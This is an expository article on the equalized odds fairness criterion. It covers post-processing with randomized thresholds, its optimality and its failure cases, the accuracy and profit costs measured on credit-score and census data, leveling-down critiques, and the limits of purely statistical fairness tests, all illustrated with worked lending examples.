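Hardt and colleagues wrote that equalized odds "might" require randomness. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, worked out the exact conditions under which a predictor can satisfy it without randomness, and found them restrictive. Such a predictor must give the same decision to all applicants with the same features. The approved applicants must then include the same share of repayers from both groups, and the same share of non-repayers, which generally happens only by coincidence. Tang and Zhang also proved that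 post-processing with randomness can turn any predictor that carries some information about the outcome into one that satisfies equalized odds and still carries some information.

### When nothing else would do better

Post-processing does not use the features. Hardt and colleagues proved that a bank still could not do better by training a new predictor with equalized odds in mind if the original score is the best possible one, meaning each applicant's true probability of repayment given their features and group. Their Proposition 5.2 states that, for any measure of loss, some predictor that uses only this score and the group is at least as good as every other predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

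The proof starts with the best fair predictor, which may use all the features in some complicated way. When an applicant from P with a score of 0.7 arrives, the bank draws a random stand-in from the people in P with that score and gives the applicant the decision the fair predictor would give the stand-in. The stand-in is exactly as likely to repay as the applicant, because the score already contains everything that the features and group reveal about repayment. Over many applicants, the new rule therefore produces each combination of group, outcome and decision as often as the fair predictor does, so it has the same error rates and the same loss. The same argument works for equal opportunity and any other criterion that depends only on how often those combinations occur.

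No bank knows the true probabilities, so Theorem 5.6 covers scores that are close to them. Among one group's repayers, the share who score above a given threshold may differ between the bank's score and the true probabilities. Let d be the largest such difference over all thresholds, both groups and both outcomes. The best post-processed predictor then has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above that of the best fair predictor. If d is 0.01 and the loss is the error rate, the post-processed predictor is at most about 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the best fair one.

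The theorem compares the result only with other predictors that satisfy equalized odds, so the result can still be poor, or much less accurate than what the bank had before. A later part of the 2016 paper measures this loss of accuracy for American credit scores. The theorem also guarantees little when the bank's original score is poor.

### When post-processing falls to chance

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, including Srebro, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, constructed a case in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) where post-processing does no better than guessing, although an accurate fair predictor exists. In a version with concrete numbers, half of all applicants repay, and the bank knows two things about each: their group, which matches the outcome 95% of the time, and one other feature, which matches it 90% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, the feature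 is independent of the group.

A predictor trained only for accuracy will rely on the group whenever the two clues disagree, since the group is the better clue. It therefore approves everybody in one group and nobody in the other. Post-processing uses only the prediction and the group, which now carry the same information, so the bank can satisfy equalized odds only by giving all applicants the same chance of approval. Half of its decisions will then be wrong. If the bank had ignored the group and used the other feature, it would have satisfied equalized odds and been wrong 10% of the time.

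This does not contradict Proposition 5.2, because the yes-or-no prediction omits the probabilities the bank needs. In the favored group, the true probability of repayment is 99% for people with the favorable feature and 68% for those without it. In the other group, the probabilities are 32% and 1%. A bank with these scores could approve exactly the people with the favorable feature by setting a threshold between 68% and 99% for the first group and between 1% and 32% for the second.

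Starting from a score does not always solve the problem. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues restrict the bank to simple models that can give weight to only a few features, as people often do when data are limited. Training then puts all the weight on group membership, and the score is as useless for post-processing as the yes-or-no prediction was. They conclude that training must take equalized odds into account. Their method trains on half the data under an approximate version of the constraint and uses the other half for post-processing. But they also prove that finding the best such predictor is computationally intractable in general, and they propose a weaker criterion that makes the problem manageable for linear models.

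Their paper also shows why nobody can verify exact equality from a sample. If a data set contains two repayers from one group and three from the other, the first group's true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The rates can match only if the predictor approves all the repayers or none. Large samples allow near matches, but a match in the sample almost never means an exact match in the population. Woodworth and colleagues therefore allow a small gap and calculate how much data is enough to detect a larger one. For the bank, where repayers from Q are 15% of all applicants, their formula gives about 69,000 records as enough to distinguish a gap of 10 percentage points from no gap with 95% confidence. Fewer records would often be enough, because the formula covers the worst case.

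### How it performs on real data

Many researchers responded to such results by looking for better methods than post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether this search had succeeded. They trained 1,000 models on each of five tasks from American census surveys, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage, with four racial groups. The models came from 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods. Additional experiments brought the total to 11,000 models.

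Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers required it to equalize the rates exactly while allowing rival methods a gap, and the methods started from models of different quality. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt first removed the fairness constraint from every model by choosing whatever thresholds made it most accurate, a step they call unprocessing. They then took the most accurate model and post-processed it to each permitted size of gap. On every task, the result matched or beat all the other models.

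This is strong evidence that Woodworth's examples are rare in data of this kind, where modern algorithms probably produce scores close to the true probabilities. The evidence does not cover images or text, which the study left out. Fairness methods may still be useful in training, since one of them produced the most accurate starting model on three of the five tasks.

Tang and Zhang proved that a predictor trained under the constraint is always at least as good as one made by post-processing a yes-or-no prediction. Their proof is compatible with the 2016 result, which they accept holds for the best possible score. A practitioner should therefore post-process the score rather than the decision. By 2026 post-processing had become routine, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) calls it "a standard tool for enforcing error rate constraints".

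### Objections to the coin flip

Randomizing equalizes the rates for groups, but it can treat individuals strangely. Small and colleagues applied the method to the credit scores from the 2016 paper, rescaled to smaller numbers. White applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with the lower score was 6.6 times more likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance of a loan, although the risk of default was only 1.03 times that at 25. Black applicants with scores between the two thresholds for their group had a 97.2% chance of a loan, a probability that no white applicant had at any score.

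Dwork and colleagues had proposed that similar people should have similar chances, and the jump at a threshold violates this rule. Ordinary thresholds have the same defect, but here the bank also ignores differences in score among applicants between the two thresholds. Small and colleagues replaced the fixed probability with curves that rise smoothly from the lower threshold to the upper one. For white applicants, accuracy was 82.42% with the fixed probability and 82.43% or 82.44% with the curves, and the error rates remained practically equal across groups. The curves therefore remove the abrupt jumps without reducing accuracy, but chance still decides the outcome for applicants between the thresholds.

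A lottery also causes trouble when people can enter it more than once. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) mentions that the same person may get inconsistent decisions. An applicant with a 20% chance of approval who applied ten times would have an 89% chance of being approved at least once, and the error rates the bank had equalized would no longer hold. Tang and Zhang raise the more basic concern that chance may be out of place in high-stakes decisions, where it matters what happens to each person.

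Accepting a small gap between the groups' rates is another way to avoid the lottery. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of up to 5 percentage points lets each group have a single fixed threshold.

### Wrong or missing group labels

Post-processing also depends on knowing each person's group, and records of race or sex are often incomplete or wrong. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019), Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern studied a bank that calculates its adjustment from records with some wrong group labels but knows the true group of each new applicant. They proved that the adjustment cannot widen either gap in error rates if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same outcome and true group, mistakes in the group labels must be unrelated to the predictions. Second, for each outcome, the shares of wrong labels in the two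 groups must add up to no more than 100%.

Suppose a random 20% of the group labels in the bank's records are wrong. Each labeled group is then a mixture of P and Q, and the true positive rates appear to be 78% and 67% instead of 80% and 60%, so the bank corrects too little. The actual gap falls from 20 percentage points to 8.5, and the number of correct decisions falls to 147, compared with 142 after a full correction. Awasthi and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their experiments. Wrong labels left some unfairness in place but usually did not increase the error.

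The second condition is easy to meet, but the first may fail. If clerks guess an applicant's race partly from the same facts that the predictor uses, their mistakes will be related to its predictions. Even a moderate violation can leave the bank with a larger gap than before. Awasthi and colleagues advise against using the method when one expects the conditions to fail.

The problem is harder if the bank has only unreliable group labels for new applicants too. An organization may, for example, deliberately scramble some of the labels to protect people's privacy. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) explains that ordinary post-processing then fails to guarantee equalized odds for the true groups, because the decisions depend on the scrambled labels. The paper gives a modified linear program that corrects for the known rate of scrambling. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework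 for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) extends post-processing to classifiers that receive no group label when they make a decision. This still requires labeled records to learn how group and outcome relate to the other features.

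## How strict equalized odds is, and what it costs

Neither equalized odds nor demographic parity implies the other. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but it violates parity when base rates differ between groups. The bank that chose carefully in P and at random in Q satisfied parity but not equalized odds. People often describe equalized odds as stricter because it requires two rates to match across groups and parity requires only one, but that does not make it a stronger version of parity. Which criterion leaves a decision maker worse off depends on the data.

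The table shows the number of correct decisions in three versions of the bank, each with 100 applicants per group. The two kinds of error are equally bad, and the bank adjusts a finished yes-or-no predictor in the way that loses the fewest correct decisions.

| | No constraint | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates 60% and 30%, perfect predictor | 200 | 200 | 170 |
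| Base rates 60% and 30%, predictor less accurate for Q | 154 | 142 | about 138 |
| Base rates both 50%, predictor less accurate for Q | 140 | 120 | 140 |

The second row uses the predictor from the post-processing example, which approves 80% of repayers in P and 60% in Q, and 20% of non-repayers in both. To reach parity, the bank would randomly approve 24 of the 68 people in Q whom the predictor rejects. In the third row, the predictor approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in P, but 60% and 40% in Q. Each group gets 50 approvals, so parity already holds. Equalized odds does not, and the bank can meet it only by making its decisions in P as inaccurate as those in Q.

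Demographic parity greatly reduces accuracy when the groups' base rates are far apart, while equalized odds does so when the predictor works much better for one group than for another.

### How much of the outcome gap reaches the decisions

When both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives the formula mentioned earlier:

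gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

Suppose the bank approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups. From P it approves 48 repayers and 8 non-repayers, for a total of 56 people. From Q it approves 24 repayers and 14 non-repayers, for a total of 38. The approval rates differ by 18 percentage points, which is 0.6 times the 30-point gap in repayment rates.

Both rates lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. If a predictor satisfies equalized odds, the gap between the groups in its predictions is therefore never larger than the gap in the outcome. When base rates differ, the two gaps are equal in size only if the predictor is right about everybody or wrong about everybody.

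Predictors built only for accuracy have no such limit. If the bank knows only which group each applicant belongs to, its most accurate policy is to approve all of P and none of Q. This policy is right about 130 of the 200 applicants, but it turns a 30-point gap in repayment rates into a 100-point gap in approval rates. Equal opportunity does not reliably prevent such exaggeration either, because it does not require equal false positive rates. A bank that approved everyone in P and exactly the 30 repayers in Q would have a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, but its approval rates would differ by 70 points.

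By the same formula, the gap in selection rates is zero only if one of the two factors is zero. Parity and equalized odds can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, a repayer has the same chance of approval as a non-repayer, so the bank's predictions are no better than chance. Bargh and colleagues prove this and add a geometric version, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. If the bank must approve a share q of a group, the group's point must lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the base rate. The slope is −2/3 for P and −7/3 for Q. Because the slopes differ, the two lines meet only at (q, q). The groups can have the same TPR and FPR only there, on the diagonal where the two rates are equal.

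In their numerical example, a bank preselects mortgage applications. A third of the 6,000 applicants who are experienced workers repay on time, but only a tenth of the 2,000 who are young workers do. The table compares four ways of selecting applicants, with the figure for experienced workers first.

| | False positive rate | True positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
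| Equalized odds | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 43% / 34% |
| Parity and equal true positive rates | 10% / 26% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| Parity and equal false positive rates | 30% / 30% | 45% / 80% | 35% / 35% |

A useful predictor can satisfy any two of the three equalities but not all three. Parity is therefore compatible with equal opportunity, but a young worker who won't repay is then about two and a half times as likely to pass the preselection as an experienced worker who won't (third row).

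This matters for audits that have no data on outcomes, like the Dutch ones described earlier. Groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse. Bargh and colleagues therefore advise investigators to determine, or at least estimate, whether base rates differ before drawing conclusions from a parity test.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues compared the cost of the criteria using a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003, taken from a Federal Reserve report to Congress. They call these FICO scores, after the best-known American brand. The scores range from 300 to 850. The protected attribute is race, with four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. They counted a person as defaulting if that person was at least 90 days late paying a debt on at least one account during the following 18 to 24 months. They did not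 have the features behind the scores and worked from the size of each group, the distribution of scores within it and the default rate at each score.

The study uses an imaginary lender that breaks even on borrowers who have an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a default costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times what it earns from a borrower who doesn't default. The 82% comes from a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, a credit score of 620, at which 18% of people default on some account. The study calculates the most profitable way to lend under each of five rules.

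| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race blind | The score threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approval rate among everyone | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost the lender 19.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity, even though equalized odds imposes one more equality. Equal opportunity cost less than a quarter as much as parity.

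The rules also differed in which creditworthy people got loans. Under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than other non-defaulters. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify. The thresholds for equal opportunity, and the average thresholds for equalized odds, fell between these extremes in every group.

Race blindness costs the lender only 0.7% of profit, but it guarantees little. The lender has hardly any reason to improve its predictions for a small group. And if it uses other data that reveal race, its decisions will approach those of the maximum-profit rule anyway.

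The percentages illustrate how the criteria work, but they are not estimates of what a real lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues count default on any account because this broader definition brings out the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds. Such defaults are much more common than defaults on new loans, which they put at about 2% for people at the cutoff. The lender also has only one score and cannot improve it. The ranking of parity and equalized odds could reverse in other data, as it does in the third row of the first table.

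### Why the second equality was so expensive

Equalized odds cost 2.75 times as much profit as equal opportunity, because the credit score separated defaulters from non-defaulters more accurately among white borrowers, who were the majority, than in any of the other three groups.

Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use this accuracy. It has to approve the same share of non-defaulters in every group, but it may refuse a larger share of white defaulters, whom it can identify more easily. Equalized odds forbids this because it also requires the lender to approve the same share of defaulters in every group. The lender is limited to error rates it can achieve in every group, so it "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group", as Hardt and colleagues put it. Because its predictions are worse, it also lends more cautiously, so non-defaulters in every group have a slightly harder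 time getting loans.

The group that is hardest to predict can cause this loss of accuracy, however small the group is. In the post-processing example, the bank lost 12 correct decisions by satisfying equalized odds, all in P. If only 10 people from Q had applied instead of 100, with the same base rate and error rates, the bank would still have lost 12, because it would still have had to bring P down to Q's rates.

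Equal opportunity works differently. With 100 applicants in each group, the bank lowered P's true positive rate because it lost only 10 correct decisions that way, and would have lost 22 by raising Q's. With only 10 applicants in Q, it would lose about 2 by raising Q's rate, so it would do that instead. Hardt and colleagues describe the same effect, writing that equal opportunity treats poorly classified groups better than well-classified ones. The drawback is that the extra approvals go mostly to people who will default, because the bank cannot tell which of the applicants it had rejected would repay.

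### Leveling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticize fairness methods that create equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. They call this leveling down, a term from philosophical debates about equality. They trace it to most of the field's aim of shrinking the gap between groups while preserving as much accuracy as possible. A method can shrink that gap by making results worse for the better-served group, without improving them for anyone else.

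One of their examples is cancer screening. Suppose a program finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. If the hospital equalizes the rates by lowering the first to 70%, it misses 20 more of every 100 cancers in that group and helps no one in the second. In their experiments, Mittelstadt and colleagues enforced equal selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates one at a time, so they did not measure how often equalized odds as a whole harms one group without helping the other. But the credit-score study leaves little doubt that it can, and in the bank example repayers in P lost loans while nobody in Q gained one.

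The criticism has been influential in medicine. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that researchers in fields like medical diagnosis have shifted from equalizing groups toward getting the best possible performance for each group, because worse performance is probably unacceptable in those fields.

Hardt and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection by arguing that the loss from less accurate decisions gives the company an incentive to improve its predictions. On this view, leveled-down error rates are a temporary penalty that the company can end by learning to predict better for the group it has neglected.

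The reply works best when the company bears most of the cost and knows how to improve. A lender that loses a fifth of its profit has a strong reason to look for better information about the borrowers it misjudges, and it can probably find some, such as rent records. The reply is much weaker for cancer screening. Patients suffer most of the harm from a missed cancer, and if a disease is harder to detect in one group for biological reasons, more data may not close the gap.

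There is also a tension in the paper's advice to use post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option, because by then the company cannot respond to the incentive. The prospect of a penalty may have encouraged it to invest earlier, but the penalty itself no longer improves anything, so anyone who wants to keep it needs another argument. One possible argument is that decision makers owe all groups equal treatment, whether or not anyone gains from it. That is easier to accept for a court or a public authority than for a hospital, where equal treatment could mean detecting fewer tumors.

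Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates, which require a system to perform acceptably well for every group. If the bank had to approve at least 80% of repayers in each group, it could keep P's rate unchanged and raise Q's, but it would lose 22 correct decisions, compared with 12 under equalized odds. A minimum rate protects people from leveling down, but it doesn't give the bank the information it lacks.

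### Newer results on the trade-off

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) examines how much usefulness a predictor loses as the permitted violation of equalized odds gets smaller. It measures the violation by how much information a prediction gives about a person's group once the outcome is known, which is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. Usefulness is how much information the prediction gives about the outcome. Each permitted level of violation then has a maximum achievable usefulness.

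Xu proved that if a developer may choose at random between predictors, each reduction in the violation lowers usefulness by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size. The last reduction can therefore lower usefulness far more than any earlier one. On a standard data set of about 45,000 bank customers, predictors with a very small violation were almost as useful as unconstrained ones, but usefulness fell steeply as the violation approached zero. A sample can also only be used to verify that gaps are small, so there is usually little reason to eliminate them entirely.

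The theorem gives developers a rough way to estimate how much usefulness they must give up for fairness. They can train one predictor that uses group membership and one that does not. If leaving out group membership reduces both the violation and the usefulness, the drop in usefulness divided by the drop in the violation estimates the minimum loss of usefulness for each further unit of fairness.

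Xu also identified conditions under which some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that every outcome occurs in every group and that, once the outcome is known, the features give no further information about a person's group. The best predictor that satisfies equalized odds is then exactly as useful as the best one that ignores group membership. The earlier example from Woodworth and colleagues, with one feature that matches the outcome 90% of the time and a group that matches it 95% of the time, meets these conditions. A bank in that example can be right 95% of the time by relying on the group, but at most 90% of the time under equalized odds. The loss disappears if the features fully determine the outcome, because a perfect predictor is then possible.

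Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, compared the downsides of demographic parity and equalized odds. They trained models whose internal representation of each person, the set of numbers from which the model computes its score, had nearly the same distribution in both groups. The predictions satisfy parity if this holds for the groups as a whole, and equalized odds if it holds separately among people with each outcome. To widen the gap in base rates, the researchers removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate or, in two sets of chest X-rays, from the female patients.

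The table shows how well the resulting scores ranked people. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person with a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Data | No constraint | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
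| Communities & Crime | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Equalized odds reduced performance by at most 0.03 on any data set, while demographic parity reduced it by between 0.07 and 0.19 on the first five. These losses are hard to compare with the 19.8% loss of profit in the credit-score study, because they measure how well the models rank people across all thresholds rather than profit at one, and because the models satisfied the criteria only approximately. If Xu is right about the last step, an approximate version of equalized odds should lose much less than an exact one. But Parikh and colleagues warn that equalized odds can make groups equal by reducing performance for those a model serves best.

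On the Dutch data, enforcing parity reduced the gap in selection rates from 30 percentage points to 1 but increased the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31. Enforcing equalized odds reduced the error-rate gap to 3 points but left a selection-rate gap of 27. The conflict was less severe on COMPAS and both sets of X-rays, where enforcing parity also made the error rates somewhat more equal. The two criteria cannot both hold exactly when base rates differ, but a model that is far from satisfying either can still move closer to both. On Communities & Crime, the equalized-odds method increased the error-rate gap it was meant to reduce, from 20 points to 28, probably because one group had fewer than 80 records for one of the outcomes.

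Parikh and colleagues also trained models on data with equal base rates, then evaluated them on data in which the base rates were increasingly far apart. The equalized-odds model's error-rate gap stayed small (5 points at first and 3 at the end), but its selection-rate gap grew from 1 point to 32. The parity model was trained to equalize selection rates, but its selection-rate gap grew from 2 points to 19.

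This is because equalized odds compares only people with the same outcome, so the share of each group that repays does not matter. Suppose the base rate in Q rose from 30% to 45%, and repayers and non-repayers still looked the same to the bank as before. The bank, with its rates of 80% and 20%, would then approve 47 people from Q instead of 38, and the gap between the groups would fall from 18 points to 9 without any change to the predictor. A recession that hit Q harder than P would widen the gap, again without any change to the predictor.

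Comparing only people with the same outcome can also hide differences between groups when the outcome is a crude category. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is typically more severe in one group. If a model must give the sick patients in both groups the same distribution of scores, the same score will mean a more severe illness in one group than in the other, and a doctor who relies on the score will not see the difference.

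## What the authors conceded: two situations that the statistics cannot tell apart

A predictor can fail equalized odds because it profiles people by race, or because it considers only their wealth and one group is poorer. In their 2016 paper, Hardt and colleagues proved that both cases can produce exactly the same error rates and the same values for every other statistic calculated from predictions, outcomes and group membership. They concluded that no test based only on such statistics can prove a predictor fair or unfair.

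### Criteria that ignore the features

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on how often each combination of prediction, outcome and protected attribute occurs (their joint distribution). For the bank's original predictor, eight counts fully describe this distribution.

| | Repayers approved | Repayers refused | Non-repayers approved | Non-repayers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
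| Group P | 48 | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| Group Q | 21 | 9 | 7 | 63 |

Anyone with these counts can check demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity without knowing what the bank asks its applicants. The similarity rule from Dwork and colleagues is not oblivious, because checking it requires comparing applicants' features.

An auditor often has nothing else to work with. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* gives the example of the journalists who examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. They had the scores of 11,575 defendants, with each defendant's race, criminal history and later offenses, but they did not know the formula or its exact inputs. Hardt and colleagues also preferred an oblivious criterion on principle, because judging the features requires an auditor to interpret them or make assumptions about what causes what,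 and they wanted to avoid such subjective judgments.

### Profiling and wealth

In both imaginary cases, half of the applicants belong to P (A = 1) and half to Q (A = −1). Repayment is Y = 1 and default is Y = −1. About 88% of applicants in P would repay, compared with 12% in Q.

In what can be called the profiling case, the bank sees each applicant's financial record, expressed as a number. Records are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around an average of 1 for repayers and −1 for non-repayers. Both distributions are the same in P and Q, so the record alone satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues consider it the intuitively fair basis for a decision. But the bank can predict better by also using group membership (A), or a stand-in for it such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. The score that predicts best is record + A.

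In the wealth case, the bank sees each applicant's wealth, and the chance of repayment depends on nothing else:

Pr(Y = 1 | wealth = w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2w)).

P is wealthier than Q on average. The best score is wealth itself, which does not seem discriminatory, since two equally wealthy people get the same score whatever their group. But it fails equalized odds, because people in P who repay are wealthier on average than people in Q who repay. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is wealth − A, which lowers every score in P by one point and raises every score in Q by one.

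| | Best prediction (fails equalized odds) | Best score that satisfies equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling case | Record + A | Record |
| Wealth case | Wealth | Wealth − A |

The repayment probabilities also match in the two cases. In the profiling case, before the bank sees the record, the odds of repaying are e² to 1 (about 7.4 to 1) for a person in P and 1 to e² for a person in Q. A record of x multiplies these odds by e^(2x), so the final odds are e^(2(x + A)) to 1. A person whose best-prediction score is r = x + A therefore repays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)), which is the formula from the wealth case.

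The scores also have the same distribution in both cases. In P, record + A is centered on 2 for the 88% who repay and on 0 for the other 12%. In Q, it is centered on 0 for the 12% who repay and on −2 for the rest. Hardt and colleagues define wealth to have this same distribution in each group. Each combination of group, score and outcome is therefore as common in one case as in the other. This remains true when the equalized-odds score is included, because it is the best-prediction score minus A in both cases.

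Access to the features does not solve the problem. A data set could have columns for group (A), record and wealth, with wealth always equal to record + A. The data would be the same whether wealth determined repayment or the bank calculated "wealth" by adding group membership to the record, so both explanations would fit perfectly.

### Three applicants

Suppose Ana belongs to P, and Ben and Cara belong to Q.

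| | Ana (P) | Ben (Q) | Cara (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized-odds score | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Best-prediction score | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of repayment | 73% | 5% | 73% |

Under equalized odds, Ana and Ben get the same score, although Ana is about 15 times as likely as Ben to repay. In the profiling case, they have the same financial record and differ only in group, so giving them the same score removes the profiling. Cara, whose record is much better, gets a higher score.

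In the wealth case, Ana is much wealthier than Ben, and giving them the same score offsets a real difference that is relevant to repayment. Ana and Cara are equally wealthy and equally likely to repay, but Cara's score is two points higher because she belongs to Q.

The adjustment also changes who gets a loan. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a bank with no constraint approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In P, it approves 98% of repayers and 50% of non-repayers. In Q, it approves 50% of repayers and 2% of non-repayers. Overall, 92% of its decisions are correct. Under equalized odds, it approves 84% of repayers and 16% of non-repayers in both groups, and 84% of its decisions are correct. In the wealth case, the bank does this by requiring a wealth of at least 1 in P but only −1 in Q. It then refuses some people in P with an 86% chance of repaying and approves some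 in Q with a 14% chance.

### Corrective discrimination

Hardt and colleagues call the adjustment in the wealth case "corrective discrimination" and compare it to affirmative action in their conclusions. They defend it by noting that the best score is, roughly, more closely tied to group membership than the outcome is. In their construction, the correlation with group is 0.83 for the score and 0.76 for repayment. The repayment rates of P and Q differ by 76 percentage points, but the unconstrained bank's approval rates differ by 84. Equalized odds reduces the approval gap to 52 points, which removes more than the 8-point excess over the repayment gap.

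Their argument about incentives is weaker in the wealth case, which assumes that repayment depends only on wealth and chance. Under that assumption, the bank has no better information to collect.

Anyone who wants a single rule for both cases must choose between the two scores, and either choice is awkward. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) illustrates the dilemma with job advertisements for software engineers. If someone declares the best predictor fair, they must accept that it may use a direct indicator of sex. Declaring the equalized-odds predictor fair means accepting that it may use sex to make a correction, even where using sex is forbidden, and a test of the outputs will not reveal that it did.

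A predictor's result on equalized odds therefore does not prove that it discriminates or that it treats people alike, since a score based only on wealth can fail and a score that adds or subtracts points by group can pass. Demographic parity is also oblivious and has the same weakness, so this is no reason to return to it.

Hardt and colleagues accept these limits. They describe their framework as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". It should reveal potential concerns, which they think nobody can resolve without a substantial investigation of the particular field. They also advise scrutinizing how the outcome is defined and collected. Their description of the framework is much more modest than the paper's opening promise of "measuring and removing discrimination", and it implies that a bank cannot settle a complaint by reporting equal error rates.

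### Which case is more realistic

Equalized odds gives the intuitively right answer in the profiling case, but *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* argues that real problems seldom resemble that case. In the profiling case, group membership affects the record only through repayment, so the record behaves like a consequence of repayment. The features a bank uses to predict future repayment normally come before it and help cause it, as wealth does.

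The paper considers an advertiser looking for programmers. Being a programmer makes people visit a programming website, whatever their sex, so a predictor that uses only those visits satisfies equalized odds. But the advertiser probably records whether someone clicks on the advertisement, not whether that person is a programmer. Clicks are an imperfect sign of being a programmer, so when clicks are the outcome, the predictor no longer exactly satisfies equalized odds. The same may apply to lending. A bank could say that past records and future repayment both reflect a borrower's reliability, but the outcome it observes is repayment, which also depends on luck.

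When features cause the outcome, equalized odds can even rule out using a feature that is unrelated to group membership. Suppose half of the borrowers in each group pay a low interest rate, which makes repayment easier. In P, 90% repay at the low rate and 80% at the high rate. In Q, the figures are 60% and 20%. A predictor that selects everyone with the low rate selects half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. But the low rate raises repayment more in Q, so 75% of the repayers there have it, compared with 53% in P. These percentages are the predictor's true positive rates, which equalized odds requires to be equal.

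The paper concludes that equalized odds is "ultimately misleading". That conclusion is too strong if the criterion is used only to raise questions, as its inventors advised, but it is a serious objection to enforcing the criterion automatically. In problems like the wealth case, a useful predictor will usually have to adjust for group membership to satisfy equalized odds.

### Resolving variables

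Hardt and five coauthors gave up the attempt to avoid causal assumptions in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017). Their method starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. An analyst then labels a variable as resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way the analyst accepts as nondiscriminatory. A predictor shows "unresolved discrimination" if a chain of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable.

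Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the overall admission rate was lower for women than for men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department, their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. If department choice counts as a resolving variable, an effect of sex on admission through department choice is acceptable, and only a direct effect would be discriminatory. This resembles the hypothetical university with medicine and computer science, except that the analyst must now also state what causes what.

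The definition separates the profiling case from the wealth case. If wealth counts as resolving, a score based on wealth shows no unresolved discrimination, because the only causal path from group to score goes through wealth. In the profiling case, the best score shows unresolved discrimination because it uses group membership, A, directly. The equalized-odds score in the wealth case also shows it, because that score subtracts A from wealth. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no criterion based on the data alone can generally make these distinctions, even if everyone agrees on which variables are resolving.

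In their framework, if there are no resolving variables, the definition becomes a causal counterpart of demographic parity, and the protected attribute may not affect the prediction at all. If the outcome is the only resolving variable, the definition becomes a causal counterpart of equalized odds. Choosing equalized odds is therefore similar to accepting any influence of race or sex on the prediction that passes through the outcome.

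Whether a variable should count as resolving is a moral question. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives the example of an employer who may not discriminate by country of origin but may still require certain language skills. He warns that accepting department choice as resolving is a "strong normative statement". Women may have chosen as they did because some departments were hostile to them.

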